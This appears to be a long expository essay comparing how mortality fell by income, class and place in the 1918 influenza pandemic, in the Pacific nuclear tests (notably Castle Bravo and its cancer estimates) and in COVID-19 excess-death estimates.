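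Murray, Lopez, Chin and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, measured how closely deaths followed income. They used only places whose registers they believed captured more than 80% of deaths, which left 27 countries, 24 US states and 9 provinces of British India. For each place they took the death rate during the pandemic and subtracted the average rate of the years before and after it. They then fitted an equation of this form:

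log(excess mortality) = *a* + *b* × log(income per head) + *c* × latitude

The model included latitude, measured as distance from the equator, in case climate affected the death rate. Latitude made no significant difference, but income did. An income 10% higher went with excess mortality 9–10% lower, so *b* is close to −1, and a place with twice the income of another would on average have had about half its death rate. Income explained roughly half of the variation, which is a lot for a single variable, but equally rich places could still have very different death rates.

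Murray and colleagues report that excess mortality varied more than 30-fold. The highest rate was 7.8% of the population, in the Central Provinces and Berar in India. News reports disagreed about the lowest. CIDRAP's *Study* (2006), from the news service of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gave it as 0.25% in Wisconsin, a 31-fold difference. Minkel's *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People* gave it as 0.2% in Denmark and quoted Murray describing an "almost 40-fold" range. On these figures, Denmark had the lowest rate, and Wisconsin presumably had the lowest among states and provinces.

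Either way, the range compares one badly hit province with a place that had very few deaths, which exaggerates the differences between whole countries. The ratio also depends heavily on the lower rate. Johnson and Mueller estimate that Denmark lost 0.41% of its population, twice Murray's figure, and by their estimates India's death rate was about 15 times Denmark's.

### A forecast based on 1918

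Murray and colleagues used the equation to estimate how many people a similar virus would have killed in 2004. They left out the latitude term, entered each country's 2004 income, and multiplied the resulting death rate by the country's population. They estimated 62 million deaths, with a range of 51 to 81 million, 96% of them in the developing world. If all these deaths occurred in one year, they would more than double the world's deaths for that year. The study was an early attempt to use the distribution of deaths in a past catastrophe to predict how they would be distributed in a future one.

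Developing countries' 96% share of the deaths makes the gap with rich countries look more extreme than it was, because about 85% of the world's people lived in developing countries. If the death rate had been the same everywhere, those countries would still have had about 85% of the deaths. A 96% share means that their death rate was about four times that of rich countries, which is still a large gap.

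Murray and colleagues thought that income was mostly a proxy for nutrition, other illnesses, living conditions and nursing care. These mainly affect vulnerability. Countermeasures had little to do with the pattern in 1918, since no country had an effective vaccine or drug. Murray expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor in future. He told Minkel that most vaccines, antivirals and antibiotics would not reach the poorest countries, or even the poor in middle-income ones.

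Two epidemiologists thought the forecast was too reassuring about rich countries. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London pointed out that it implied a death rate there only a third as high as in 1918, which he called optimistic. He also warned that HIV, which did not exist in 1918 and had infected 35 million people by 2006, might make influenza deadlier in poor countries. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota told CIDRAP that rich countries had become fragile in new ways. They depended on just-in-time deliveries, had almost no spare hospital beds, and imported most of their medicines. People used to growing their own food might cope better if trade stopped.

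Osterholm's objection is more fundamental. If he is right, wealth could make a country more vulnerable once a pandemic is bad enough to halt production and transport, and no data from 1918 would show this. The forecast also applies the equation to countries that were far richer in 2004 than any in the 1918 data, which means assuming that each further doubling of income halves deaths again.

The age of the victims is another reason for caution. The 1918 virus was unusually deadly to young adults, so poor countries gained little protection from having young populations. A young population gives much more protection against a virus that mainly kills old people, as the COVID-19 virus did, so that pandemic was a difficult test for the forecast.

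Murray and colleagues also wrote that most of the burden would fall on developing countries, however lethal the virus was. But if a virus killed most people, the death rate in poor countries could not be many times the rate in rich ones. The forecast is about a virus that kills at most a few percent of people, and the 1918 data cannot support it for much deadlier viruses.

### Rich and poor in the same country

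The Norwegian demographer Svenn-Erik Mamelund studied Kristiania, now Oslo, to test whether poor people died more often than their richer neighbours, which a comparison of countries can't show. Annual censuses there recorded every resident by name. The First World War hardly disturbed Norway's records because the country was neutral.

Mamelund linked death certificates from two parishes to the censuses of February 1918 and February 1919. Frogner, in the west of the city, was wealthy, and Grønland-Wexels, in the east, was mostly working-class. He followed about 47,000 people, of whom 250 died of influenza or its usual complications. The death rate was 3.7 per 1,000 people recorded in Frogner and 6.7 per 1,000 in Grønland-Wexels.

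After adjusting for age, sex and marital status, he found that the death rate was 34% lower among the bourgeoisie and 30% lower among the white-collar middle class than among manual workers. Among people of the same class, age and sex, the death rate was also 60% higher in the eastern parish.

Within each parish, however, the differences between classes were not statistically significant. Mamelund suggests that the people in each parish were too alike for a difference to emerge, and with only 81 deaths in Frogner, chance could easily have hidden one. Mamelund and colleagues report that in a later version of the study, published in 2006, apartment size and parish predicted death but occupational class did not. Housing and neighbourhood may have protected the middle class, or they may be better measures of wealth than occupation.

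*Social Class and Excess Mortality in Sweden During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, by Bengtsson and colleagues, examined everyone in Sweden aged 30 to 59. It compared each class's deaths with its deaths in the same month a year earlier, to separate the pandemic's effect from the ordinary gap in mortality between classes. According to the summary in *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics*, low-skilled workers had the highest excess mortality, and skilled workers had significantly less than either low-skilled or unskilled workers. Excess mortality therefore differed by class, but it was not highest in the poorest occupations and did not follow a steady social gradient.

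Kyra Grantz and colleagues (2016) mapped 7,971 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in Chicago over seven weeks in the autumn of 1918 and compared them with census data for 496 small areas. Deaths rose by about a third for every ten-point increase in the percentage of residents who could not read, after adjustment for age, population density, unemployment and home ownership. Mamelund and colleagues note that the virus also spread faster in areas with more illiteracy, unemployment and crowding, so greater exposure probably explains part of the difference in deaths. A study of areas can't establish that the illiterate residents were the ones who died. According to *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics*, the American cities with the most illiteracy also had about 2 more excess deaths per 1,000 people than those with the least, a difference equal to about a third of the national death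 rate.

Other studies found no difference by class. On the New Zealand troopship *Tahiti*, 77 of about 1,200 people died. Prewar occupation had no bearing on who survived, but sleeping quarters did. *Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918* reports 146 deaths per 1,000 people who slept in cabins with bunks and 34 per 1,000 elsewhere, where people slept in hammocks. A sample of New Zealand soldiers' records also showed no effect of class. Soldiers ate the same food, lived in similar quarters and saw the same doctors. If class affects survival through living conditions, it should matter least in an army, so these results are weak evidence against a class difference among civilians.

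The evidence from England and Wales fits less well with the view that poverty mattered. A study of 305 districts found no link between death rates and crowding. Another found that more deprived counties had higher death rates in the first and third waves, but not in the autumn wave, which was the deadliest. That study measured deprivation with scores from 2000, more than 80 years later, so the lack of a link in the autumn wave is hard to interpret.

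Mamelund and colleagues searched for every study of social status and pandemic influenza up to November 2017 and found nine on the 1918 pandemic. Six reported worse outcomes for poorer people on at least one measure, and three reported no difference. Pooling seven estimates, they found that the lowest-status group's odds of a bad outcome were 1.42 times those of the highest-status group (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.83). When the outcome is rare, this odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two groups' rates.

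The average of 1.42 combines estimates for illness with estimates for death, and one of the estimates comes from Murray's comparison of countries. Mamelund and colleagues found no studies with African data and few from Asia, where most of the victims lived. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that poorer people usually had a moderately higher risk within the rich countries that researchers have studied.

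The gap in death rates between rich and poor within a city was much smaller than the gap between countries, even though cities could be very unequal. In Kristiania, the top 5% of earners received 32% of all income in 1907. If personal income had protected people there as strongly as national income appeared to in Murray's equation, the bourgeoisie would have died at a small fraction of the workers' rate, instead of about two-thirds of it. National income must therefore partly reflect things that rich and poor in the same country share, such as clean water, working hospitals and fewer other infectious diseases.

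### Were the victims really healthy?

Poverty could also have made people more likely to die in the pandemic by making them ill before it began. Acuna-Soto, Viboud and Chowell (2011), in *Influenza and Pneumonia Mortality in 66 Large Cities in the United States*, compared each city's pneumonia death rates in 1910–17 with those in 1918–20. Cities with high rates before the pandemic tended to have high rates during it, with a correlation of 0.64 to 0.72. Whatever made pneumonia deaths common in a city in ordinary years seems to have made the pandemic worse too.

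Amanda Wissler and Sharon DeWitte (2023) looked for the same effect in individuals by examining the shinbones of 369 people in a skeleton collection from Cleveland, Ohio. Infection, injury or poor nutrition can cause new bone to form on the shin, and a growth that was still active at death is a sign of recent ill health. During the pandemic, people with active growths had more than twice the risk of death of those in the comparison group. The difference held among young people too. Most of the skeletons came from unclaimed bodies, so the study mainly compares sick poor people with healthier poor people. Still, it is direct evidence against the claim that strong people were more likely to die. Doctors may have remembered the deaths of vigorous young patients because those deaths were shocking.

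None of the six studies that found a social difference in 1918 could adjust for earlier illness. Mamelund and colleagues concede that tuberculosis or other diseases might explain some or all of the gap. Even then, if poor housing gave a labourer tuberculosis and the tuberculosis made influenza fatal, poverty still contributed to the death.

### Samoa and New Zealand

The largest differences in mortality depended on whether the virus arrived. New Zealand had occupied Western Samoa, a German colony, in 1914. In November 1918 the steamer *Talune* brought influenza there from Auckland, and the New Zealand administration let passengers ashore although some were ill. About 8,500 people, more than a fifth of the population, died within a few months. Johnson and Mueller give death rates of 220 and 236 per 1,000. The lower rate is probably closer to the truth, because they calculated the higher one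 using the 1921 population, which no longer included the dead.

In neighbouring American Samoa, the US naval governor, John Poyer, imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody is known to have died of influenza. The two territories had similar people, climates and incomes, and Murray's equation would have predicted similar death rates for them. Vulnerability was probably similar too, but only the American administration prevented exposure. In both territories, foreign officials made the decision and Samoans had no vote on it.

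Even an imperfect quarantine could help. Australia's kept the virus out until early 1919, after the worst wave had passed elsewhere, and the country had 2.7 deaths per 1,000 people. Among New Zealanders of European descent, who were about as well off, the rate was 5.8. But islands can close their ports more easily than most countries can close their borders, so the lesson applies less well to a place like India.

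Within New Zealand, Māori had a death rate of 42.4 per 1,000, about seven times the rate among European New Zealanders. The gap is far wider than any between classes in Oslo, although both groups lived under one government. Poverty, crowded housing and distance from doctors are likely reasons. People in remote communities had also encountered fewer related viruses, which may have left them with less immunity. High death rates elsewhere in the Pacific, about 55 per 1,000 in Fiji and 160 in Nauru, fit this explanation. But death rates alone can't separate the effects of low immunity from those of poverty and colonial rule, because the same communities often faced all three.

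### Black Americans and immunity

Poverty alone cannot easily explain how the pandemic affected Black Americans. In ordinary years they died of influenza and pneumonia at a much higher rate than white Americans, but the ratio between the two rates fell sharply in the autumn of 1918. Some surveys found that Black people were less likely than white people to catch influenza, though more likely to die if they did.

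Martin Eiermann and colleagues (2022) found that the ratio of non-white to white death rates from influenza and pneumonia fell in cities across the United States during the 1918 pandemic. They found little evidence that segregation, city health measures or infection in the mild spring wave explained the fall. They tentatively suggest that the ratio fell because Black and white Americans had differed in their childhood exposure to the influenza pandemic of 1889–92. The immune system's first encounter with influenza can affect how it responds to later strains.

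Race could still have mattered even though the ratio fell. *Lessons (Not) Learned* found that deaths in Chicago were concentrated near industrial areas, especially around Black and immigrant neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods of US-born white residents had low death rates whether or not they were near industry. Part of the national change may also be arithmetic, because the ratio falls whenever a disaster adds a similar number of deaths per 1,000 to both groups.

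Immunity could hide differences between classes as well. *1918 pandemic morbidity* reports that illness was more common among the poor in the first wave and among the rich in the second, which came in autumn. Poor people, who were less able to keep away from others, may have caught the milder virus in the first wave and gained some protection against the deadlier one in the second. If so, a study of the autumn wave alone would understate how much more often the poor had been infected.

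## Nuclear testing in the Pacific since 1946

Three nuclear powers chose to test their bombs in the Pacific, whereas nobody chose where the influenza virus would strike in 1918. The United States tested in the Marshall Islands from 1946 to 1958, Britain in the central Pacific in 1957 and 1958, and France in Polynesia from 1966 to 1996. The governments that ordered the tests were thousands of miles away, and the islanders had little or no say in the decisions.

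The foreign administration of Western Samoa failed to keep the influenza virus out. In the Marshall Islands, one government created the hazard itself, chose the test site and decided whom to relocate, so it had more control over exposure than any government had in the 1918 pandemic.

### Why the United States used the atolls

After the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to know what atomic bombs would do to ships. It needed a sheltered lagoon for the target fleet, close to air bases and under American control but far from the United States. The Marshall Islands, low coral atolls that US forces had taken from Japan in 1944, met these requirements. *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025) quotes Admiral William Blandy, who ran the first tests there, calling the atolls "a few miserable islands of insignificant economic value".

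The test islands were far from the United States, but other people lived near them. After the first atomic test, in New Mexico in 1945, Stafford Warren, the army doctor responsible for radiation safety, recommended that nobody live within 150 miles of another explosion that size. The inhabited atoll of Rongelap was 110 miles from Bikini, the first Pacific test site. In April 1948, after three tests in the islands, Rear Admiral Parsons reported that most of the Marshall Islands did not meet the weather requirements for a test site, which included winds that would not carry fallout onto nearby land.

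The United States kept testing there for another ten years. By 1958 it had exploded 66 or 67 bombs, depending on how one counts, at or near Bikini and Enewetak atolls. Their combined force was 108.5 megatons (million tons of TNT), more than a hundred times that of all the atmospheric tests in Nevada.

### What the islanders agreed to

On 10 February 1946, Commodore Ben Wyatt spoke to the people of Bikini after church. He compared them to the children of Israel and asked them to give up their island "for the welfare of all men". Their leader, Juda, replied that everything was in God's hands, and the community left in March.

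It is hard to call this consent. The US government had chosen the site a month earlier, so a refusal would probably have changed nothing. The Bikinians also felt indebted to the Americans, who had brought food and doctors and ended a Japanese occupation under which many Marshallese starved. According to Makhijani, many Bikinians expected to return soon.

In 1947 the United Nations made the United States trustee of the islands. The agreement let it build military bases there, but required it to protect the inhabitants' health and guard them against the loss of their land. The islanders could petition the UN but had no vote in American elections. In April 1954 a group of Marshallese leaders asked the UN to have the tests stopped or, failing that, made safer. The United States exploded three more bombs there within a month.

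Officials moved some communities and left others in place. *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands*, by Simon, Bouville and colleagues, lists the relocations. The navy took the Bikinians to Rongerik, a smaller atoll where they were soon starving, then to Kwajalein and finally, in November 1948, to Kili. It moved the people of Enewetak to Ujelang in December 1947. For the first tests in 1946, it also moved the people of Rongelap to Lae, which the fallout from those tests did not reach. Officials had therefore once considered Rongelap too close for safety, but in 1954 they left its people at home during a test about 700 times as powerful as the one in New Mexico.

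### Castle Bravo

That test, code-named Castle Bravo, was the first in a series of thermonuclear explosions, which use nuclear fusion to release far more energy than the bombs dropped on Japan. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons.

At six o'clock the evening before the test, forecasters told the commanders that the winds had become less favourable. By midnight they had worsened again, and the wind at 20,000 feet was blowing towards Rongelap. The commanders judged it too slow to matter and decided to go ahead. They added a flight to look for ships in the area but did not evacuate the islanders.

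The bomb exploded on the surface at Bikini early on 1 March 1954 with a force of 15 megatons. It destroyed two islands and part of a third, and threw up a cloud of pulverised coral mixed with radioactive material, which the wind carried east. About four hours later, American weather observers on Rongerik saw a mist, and their radiation meter later went off its scale. On Rongelap the fallout fell like snow on houses, food and drinking water. Children played with it and rubbed it on their skin, and some islanders developed burns.

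The navy took 82 people off Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae about two days after the explosion, and 157 people off Utrik, further east, some hours later. Makhijani, relying on a 1997 medical history, writes that the 28 American observers left about a day before the people of Rongelap, but Simon and colleagues give 3 March for both groups. Nobody evacuated the other atolls that the fallout reached. The fallout also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died seven months later.

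Doctors measure radiation doses in grays, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. Without intensive care, a sudden whole-body dose of 3.2 to 4.5 grays kills about half of people within 60 days. Simon and colleagues estimate that adults on Rongelap received about 1.6 grays from sources outside the body over the whole testing period, most of it from Bravo. The thyroid absorbs iodine, including the radioactive iodine in fallout, so the adults' thyroids received another 7.6 grays from swallowed fallout. The youngest children's thyroids received about 23 grays in total.

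The weather briefings show that the commanders knew of the danger and accepted it on the islanders' behalf, although American accounts have generally called the contamination an accident caused by unexpected winds. The briefings do not show that anyone wanted to expose the islanders. People can cause this kind of harm without wanting to, whether they are testing a bomb or an AI system that could injure outsiders.

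### Patients and research subjects

American doctors treated the people of Rongelap and Utrik and monitored their health for decades, but also used them for research. The Utrik community had been living on Utrik again since June 1954. In 1956, advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission discussed Utrik, which one of them called the most contaminated place in the world. The advisers wanted to measure how much radioactive material people absorbed in such a place, because no such data existed. The minutes record the remark that the islanders did not live as "civilized people" do but were "more like to us than the mice".

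Going home early probably increased the radiation dose of Utrik's people. Rongelap had received several times as much fallout as Utrik, but its people stayed away for three years, while Utrik's returned after three months. Simon and colleagues estimate that long-lived radioactive material in food and soil gave Utrik adults a bone marrow dose of 33 milligrays, about twice what Rongelap adults received from the same sources. That was about a fifth of the Utrik adults' total bone marrow dose.

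The researchers compared the Rongelap evacuees with 117 members of the same community who had been away when Bravo exploded, but this control group had also been exposed to radiation. Its members had lived on Rongelap during earlier tests and moved back there with the evacuees in 1957. Their bone marrow received about 20 times as much radiation from sources inside the body as that of people on Majuro, a southern atoll.

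### How many cancers the tests caused

Nobody can directly count the cancers the tests caused, because the Marshall Islands had no reliable cancer register during those decades and tumours caused by radiation can't be told apart from others. In 2010 Land, Bouville and colleagues, most of them at the US National Cancer Institute, estimated the number in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks from Exposure to Regional Radioactive Fallout*.

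The researchers began with the estimated dose for people of each age on each atoll in each year. They got the increase in cancer risk per gray from studies of other irradiated groups, mainly the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They then multiplied this increase by the ordinary cancer rate, which they had to take from American data and adjust to resemble the rate among native Hawaiians.

For example, a 12-year-old girl might receive a thyroid dose of 40 milligrays. Land and colleagues calculate that this raises her risk of thyroid cancer by an average of about 17%, after allowing for uncertainty and the slow delivery of the dose. Her lifetime risk without the radiation is a little over 1%, so the radiation would cause about two extra cases among 1,000 girls like her.

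They applied this method to the 24,783 Marshallese alive at some time between 1948 and 1970. The table's last column shows extra cancers divided by all expected cancers, with a 90% uncertainty range.

| Group | Cancers expected without fallout | Extra cancers | Share due to fallout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap and Ailinginae evacuees | 34 | 41 | 55% (28–69%) |
| Utrik community | 110 | 12 | 10% (2.4–22%) |
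| Kwajalein and other mid-latitude atolls | 2,600 | 57 | 2.2% (0.5–4.8%) |
| Majuro and other southern atolls | 7,800 | 61 | 0.8% (0.2–1.8%) |
| All | 10,600 | 170 | 1.6% (0.4–3.4%) |

The national figure of 1.6% is an average of very unequal risks. The 82 people from Rongelap and Ailinginae were 0.3% of the population studied but had about a quarter of the extra cancers. That is one extra cancer for every two people, compared with about seven per 1,000 in the whole population. The difference is even greater for thyroid cancer, since Land and colleagues attribute 95% of the cases in that group to fallout.

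About 118 of the 170 extra cancers occurred on the mid-latitude and southern atolls, where fallout caused only a small share of all cancers but many more people lived. A doctor there could not tell which patients had cancer because of the tests. If a government helps only the groups with the highest risk, it will miss most of the people it has harmed.

The total is uncertain, with a range from 44 to 380. The ordinary cancer rates are also approximate, but errors in them affect both columns of cancers, so the percentages are more reliable than the counts.

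### Why the estimates differ

Six years earlier, the National Cancer Institute had estimated the toll at about 530 extra cancers, an increase of 9%, in *Estimation of the Baseline Number of Cancers Among Marshallese* (2004). The institute had worked quickly, for a Senate committee, and chosen assumptions more likely to overstate the doses than understate them. Some results could not be literally true, such as 148 extra cancers among the 82 people of Rongelap and Ailinginae. The institute warned that the figures for thyroid and colon cancer there were crude upper limits.

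The later study replaced these assumptions with separate estimates for 20 tests and arrived at much lower doses, which reduced the projected number of extra cancers by about two-thirds. The percentage fell further, from 9% to 1.6%, because the new study also included people born as late as 1970. Most of those born after 1954 had received little radiation, so they added thousands of ordinary cancers but very few extra ones.

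Makhijani, whose work Greenpeace Germany funded, thinks the official account has understated the harm. He points out that the 2004 report gave an average thyroid dose of 270 milligrays on atolls that it called "low exposure". The average for residents evacuated from Pripyat, the town next to the Chernobyl nuclear plant, was 170 milligrays. He is right that exposure on these atolls was low only compared with Rongelap.

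But on the newer estimates, the comparison with Pripyat does not hold for some of these atolls. Simon and colleagues estimate that the thyroid dose on Kwajalein, one of the "low exposure" atolls, was 89 milligrays for adults and about 160 for the most exposed children. The comparison still holds for Ailuk, a mid-latitude atoll that nobody evacuated, where adults received about 220 milligrays.

Other researchers have estimated far higher doses. Sanford Cohen & Associates, a consulting firm, put the adult thyroid dose from swallowed fallout on Utrik at 27 grays, while Simon and colleagues put it at 0.76. The firm's John Mauro told Congress that government scientists had left out radiation from the passing cloud and from fallout on skin and clothing, and had made doubtful assumptions about when the fallout arrived. He also said the higher doses better matched the islanders' blood counts.

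Simon and colleagues maintain that the passing cloud contributed little compared with fallout on the ground, and that most particles on the northern atolls were too large for people to inhale many of them. Their estimates of how much fallout landed agree well with later measurements of radioactive caesium in the soil. Their estimates of how much people swallowed are less certain. They are based on pooled urine samples that doctors collected about two weeks after Bravo from adults exposed on Rongelap, Ailinginae and Rongerik. For Utrik and everywhere else, Simon and colleagues assumed that people swallowed the same proportion of the local fallout.

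The 2010 figures are the best available because they use the most data and cover every inhabited atoll, but it would not be very surprising if the true toll were several times higher. In all the estimates, the northern atolls had by far the highest risk.

Direct examinations of the islanders have produced limited evidence. Between 1993 and 1997, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues screened 3,709 people born before the Bravo test, about 60% of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007). Marshallese women have reported stillbirths and babies with severe deformities. Makhijani considers a link with fallout plausible, but nobody has studied it systematically across the country.

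### French and British tests

France first tested its bombs in the Algerian Sahara. After Algeria became independent, France moved the programme to Moruroa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia. It carried out 193 tests there, including 41 atmospheric explosions between 1966 and 1974. Polynesians could vote in French elections, but they were a tiny minority of the electorate.

In 2022 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues used declassified documents to recalculate the doses from several of these tests and found that official estimates were often two to ten times too low. The cloud from a 1974 test passed over Tahiti, where most of the territory's people lived. They calculated that about 110,000 people, some 90% of the population, could have received more than one millisievert that year. A millisievert is a unit of dose that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches.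 For whole-body gamma rays, it is about the same as a milligray.

A dose of that size implies a small individual risk. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* estimated that the tests would cause 29 extra thyroid cancers (range 8 to 97) over the lifetimes of everyone who lived there at the time, compared with 1,524 expected without the tests. A second method gave 15 extra cases. Both estimates are at most about 2% of the expected number, which is close to the share of all cancers that Land and colleagues attribute to fallout in the Marshall Islands.

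High cancer rates alone are poor evidence of harm from the French tests. According to *Cancer mortality in French Polynesia between 1984 and 1992*, Polynesians died of thyroid cancer more often than Māori and Hawaiians, whose death rates from it were among the highest recorded. But all 14 people who died of it in those years lived more than 1,000 km from Moruroa, and all had been adults when atmospheric testing began, whereas radioactive iodine mainly causes thyroid cancer in people exposed as children. New Caledonia, more than 4,500 km from the test site, also had a very high incidence of thyroid cancer.

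Britain exploded nine bombs at Malden and Kiritimati, then called Christmas Island, in 1957 and 1958. The United States exploded 24 more near Kiritimati in 1962. Kiritimati was part of a British colony, and several hundred islanders lived there. Most of the bombs exploded high in the air, which reduces local fallout, but researchers know much less about the islanders' radiation doses than about those of the Marshallese.

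### Fallout on everyone else

Atmospheric testing also exposed the whole world to fallout. After the 1954 tests, monitoring stations found patches of heavy fallout as far away as Colombo and Mexico City. But the average dose outside the test areas was far lower. According to UN scientists, the worldwide average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.1 to 0.2 millisieverts for the year. Adults on Majuro, who were among the less exposed Marshallese, received about 10 milligrays of external radiation over the whole testing period, dozens of times the worldwide average for 1963.

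A very small risk can still cause many deaths when billions of people share it. Makhijani attributes roughly 100,000 cancer deaths worldwide to the tests in the Marshall Islands, compared with the 170 extra cancers in the islands themselves. He took a 1991 estimate of 430,000 deaths from all atmospheric testing and assigned about a quarter of them to these tests. The calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose even when doses are tiny, which nobody can verify directly.

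If that estimate is roughly right, the tests killed about three of every 100,000 people alive around 1960. In the Marshall Islands, Land and colleagues' figures amount to almost 700 extra cancers per 100,000 people. Some of those cancers were not fatal, but the islanders' risk of dying from the tests was still probably more than a hundred times the world average. Although the islanders bore by far the highest risk, almost all the victims lived elsewhere.

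The US government also exposed American civilians to fallout. Tests in Nevada gave residents of the worst-hit counties in Idaho and Montana average thyroid doses of 120 to 160 milligrays, higher than the adult dose on Kwajalein in the 2010 estimates. But the government exploded its largest bombs in the Pacific, and all the atmospheric tests in Nevada had a combined yield of about a megaton.

### Land, food and displacement

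The navy moved the Bikinians before the tests, so they received about the same external dose as the people of Majuro. By cancer figures alone, they look like one of the luckier communities. But they lost their homes, which the military burned, and the atoll where their ancestors had lived for many generations. Most of them still live on Kili, which has no lagoon to fish in.

Attempts to return have failed. Some Bikinians went back in the 1970s but had to leave because of the radiation. The people of Rongelap returned to their atoll in 1957 but left in 1985. The main difficulty is that crops absorb caesium from the soil, so returning families would have to depend on imported food or accept a higher radiation dose.

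Some of Enewetak's people went home in 1980, after the United States had put part of the atoll's contaminated soil in a bomb crater on Runit Island and covered it with a concrete dome. The crater has no lining, so seawater can reach the waste. Makhijani notes that the dome holds about a quarter of a kilogram of plutonium and the lagoon about 30 kilograms, so a leak would add little to what is already in the water. The United States left the waste at Enewetak, although, as Makhijani also notes, it shipped home the most contaminated material after its bombers crashed in Spain and Greenland in the 1960s.

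The Marshall Islands has no facilities for treating cancer, so patients have to travel abroad. This increases the harm from each case, including the many that radiation did not cause.

### Compensation

In 1986 the Marshall Islands became a sovereign nation under the Compact of Free Association with the United States. As part of the settlement, the United States put $150 million into a fund, which it regards as full and final payment for the damage. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal then decided how much the victims should receive.

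The tribunal compensated anyone who had lived in the islands during the tests and had an illness on its list, without requiring proof that radiation had caused it. The National Cancer Institute reports that the tribunal had made 2,046 awards for personal injury by June 2004, including 72 for skin burns. Because the tribunal presumed the cause, this number is consistent with the much lower estimate of 170 cancers. The tribunal eventually awarded more than $2 billion, mostly for damage to land, but its fund was far too small to cover this. The fund paid most of the money owed for injuries but less than 1% of the awards for land.

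The islanders asked Congress for more compensation and sued in American courts, without success. A new version of the Compact in 2024 provided roughly $2.3 billion over 20 years, some of which the Marshallese government may spend on communities affected by the tests. But it did not reopen the settlement or require the United States to pay the tribunal's awards.

It also left the rules on medical care unchanged. The Department of Energy provides cancer screening and treatment only to people exposed to Bravo's fallout on Rongelap and Utrik, and says it has no authority to include anyone else. According to Land and colleagues' figures, about 70% of the extra cancers were on other atolls. *Health consequences and health systems response to the Pacific U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (2007) concluded that existing medical programmes and payments had not adequately dealt with the health effects.

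France passed a compensation law in 2010. Applicants must have lived in an affected area and have a cancer on an official list, but the authorities can refuse them by showing that their dose was below one millisievert a year. The recalculated doses matter in practice because they put most Polynesians of that generation above the limit for 1974. In 2025 a French parliamentary inquiry recommended abolishing the limit.

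The United States has treated its own citizens more generously by not capping their total compensation at the size of a single fund. Under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests and developed certain cancers could claim $50,000. After the scheme lapsed in 2024, Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payment to $100,000 and extended it to people exposed to the first atomic test, in New Mexico, but not to the Marshallese.

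## Who died of COVID-19

COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, as influenza had in 1918, and people again said that it struck everyone alike. On 31 March 2020 Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, tweeted that the virus was "the great equalizer", just after his brother, a television presenter, had caught it. At about the same time Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, wrote that the virus "takes the rich and the poor".

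Within days, Jones and Jones replied in *Covid-19 is anything but an 'equalizer'* that the 1918 influenza had killed more people in poor communities. They agreed with Cuomo that anyone could fall ill, but thought it misleading to call the disease an equalizer.

The first death records supported them. In early April Gotham Gazette, a New York news site, reported that at least 40% of the people COVID-19 had killed in Michigan were Black, in a state where Black people were 14% of the population. On 8 April New York City and State released figures showing that, after adjustment for age, Black and Hispanic residents of the city had died at about twice the rate of white residents. Jumaane Williams, the city's Public Advocate, said of the figures that "the bias has a body count". They contradicted the claim Cuomo had made eight days earlier.

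### Estimating deaths without records

Comparing countries took much longer, because many of them could not count their dead. The BMJ reported that 70 countries produced no cause-of-death certificates. Governments had reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) put excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, with a range of 13.23 to 16.58 million.

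Only 100 of the 194 member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had national death counts for each month. They included 51 of the 53 countries in WHO's European region but only 6 of the 47 in its African region. For most of the others, Msemburi and colleagues first estimated how many deaths to expect in a normal month, then multiplied this by a factor θ:

predicted deaths = expected deaths × θ

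If a country would normally have 10,000 deaths in a month and θ is 1.2, the model predicts 12,000 deaths, of which 2,000 are excess. Msemburi and colleagues calculated θ from each country's reported COVID-19 death rate, share of positive tests, restrictions, temperature, income group, and rates of diabetes and fatal heart disease. They used data from the countries with good records to estimate how much weight to give each factor.

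This works only if the same relationships hold where records are missing. Msemburi and colleagues tested the model by hiding one country's data at a time and predicting it from the rest, but they warn that countries without records may differ systematically from those with them.

India had almost a third of the estimated deaths, more than any other country, and needed a different method. Msemburi and colleagues had death counts from 17 of India's 36 states and territories, and assumed that these states' share of national deaths had stayed the same. They estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, with a range of 3.31 to 6.45 million, which is about ten times the official COVID-19 toll. The Indian government rejected the estimate.

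Other researchers reached similar totals. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, part of the Global Burden of Disease project, estimated 15.9 million excess deaths over the two years. *World Health Statistics 2026* revised WHO's earlier estimates and extended them through 2023, giving a total of 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023. The revision lowered the estimated increase in deaths in 2020 from 8.0% to 6.2% and barely changed the estimate for 2021, the worst year.

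### Rich, poor and middle-income countries

*14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, published by WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), groups the excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 by country income. The table compares each income group's share of those deaths with its approximate share of the world's population. A figure of 1 in the last column means an excess death rate equal to the world average.

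| Income group | Share of excess deaths | Share of population | Death rate relative to world average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 16% | 0.9 |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 32% | 0.9 |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 43% | 1.2 |
| Low | 4% | 9% | 0.4 |

Death rates varied widely within these income groups. More than half the people in the upper-middle group lived in China, which sealed its borders and had hardly any excess deaths before 2022. Excluding China, upper-middle-income countries had about twice the death rate of rich ones. The lower-middle group's rate was high because of India, and would otherwise have been slightly below that of rich countries.

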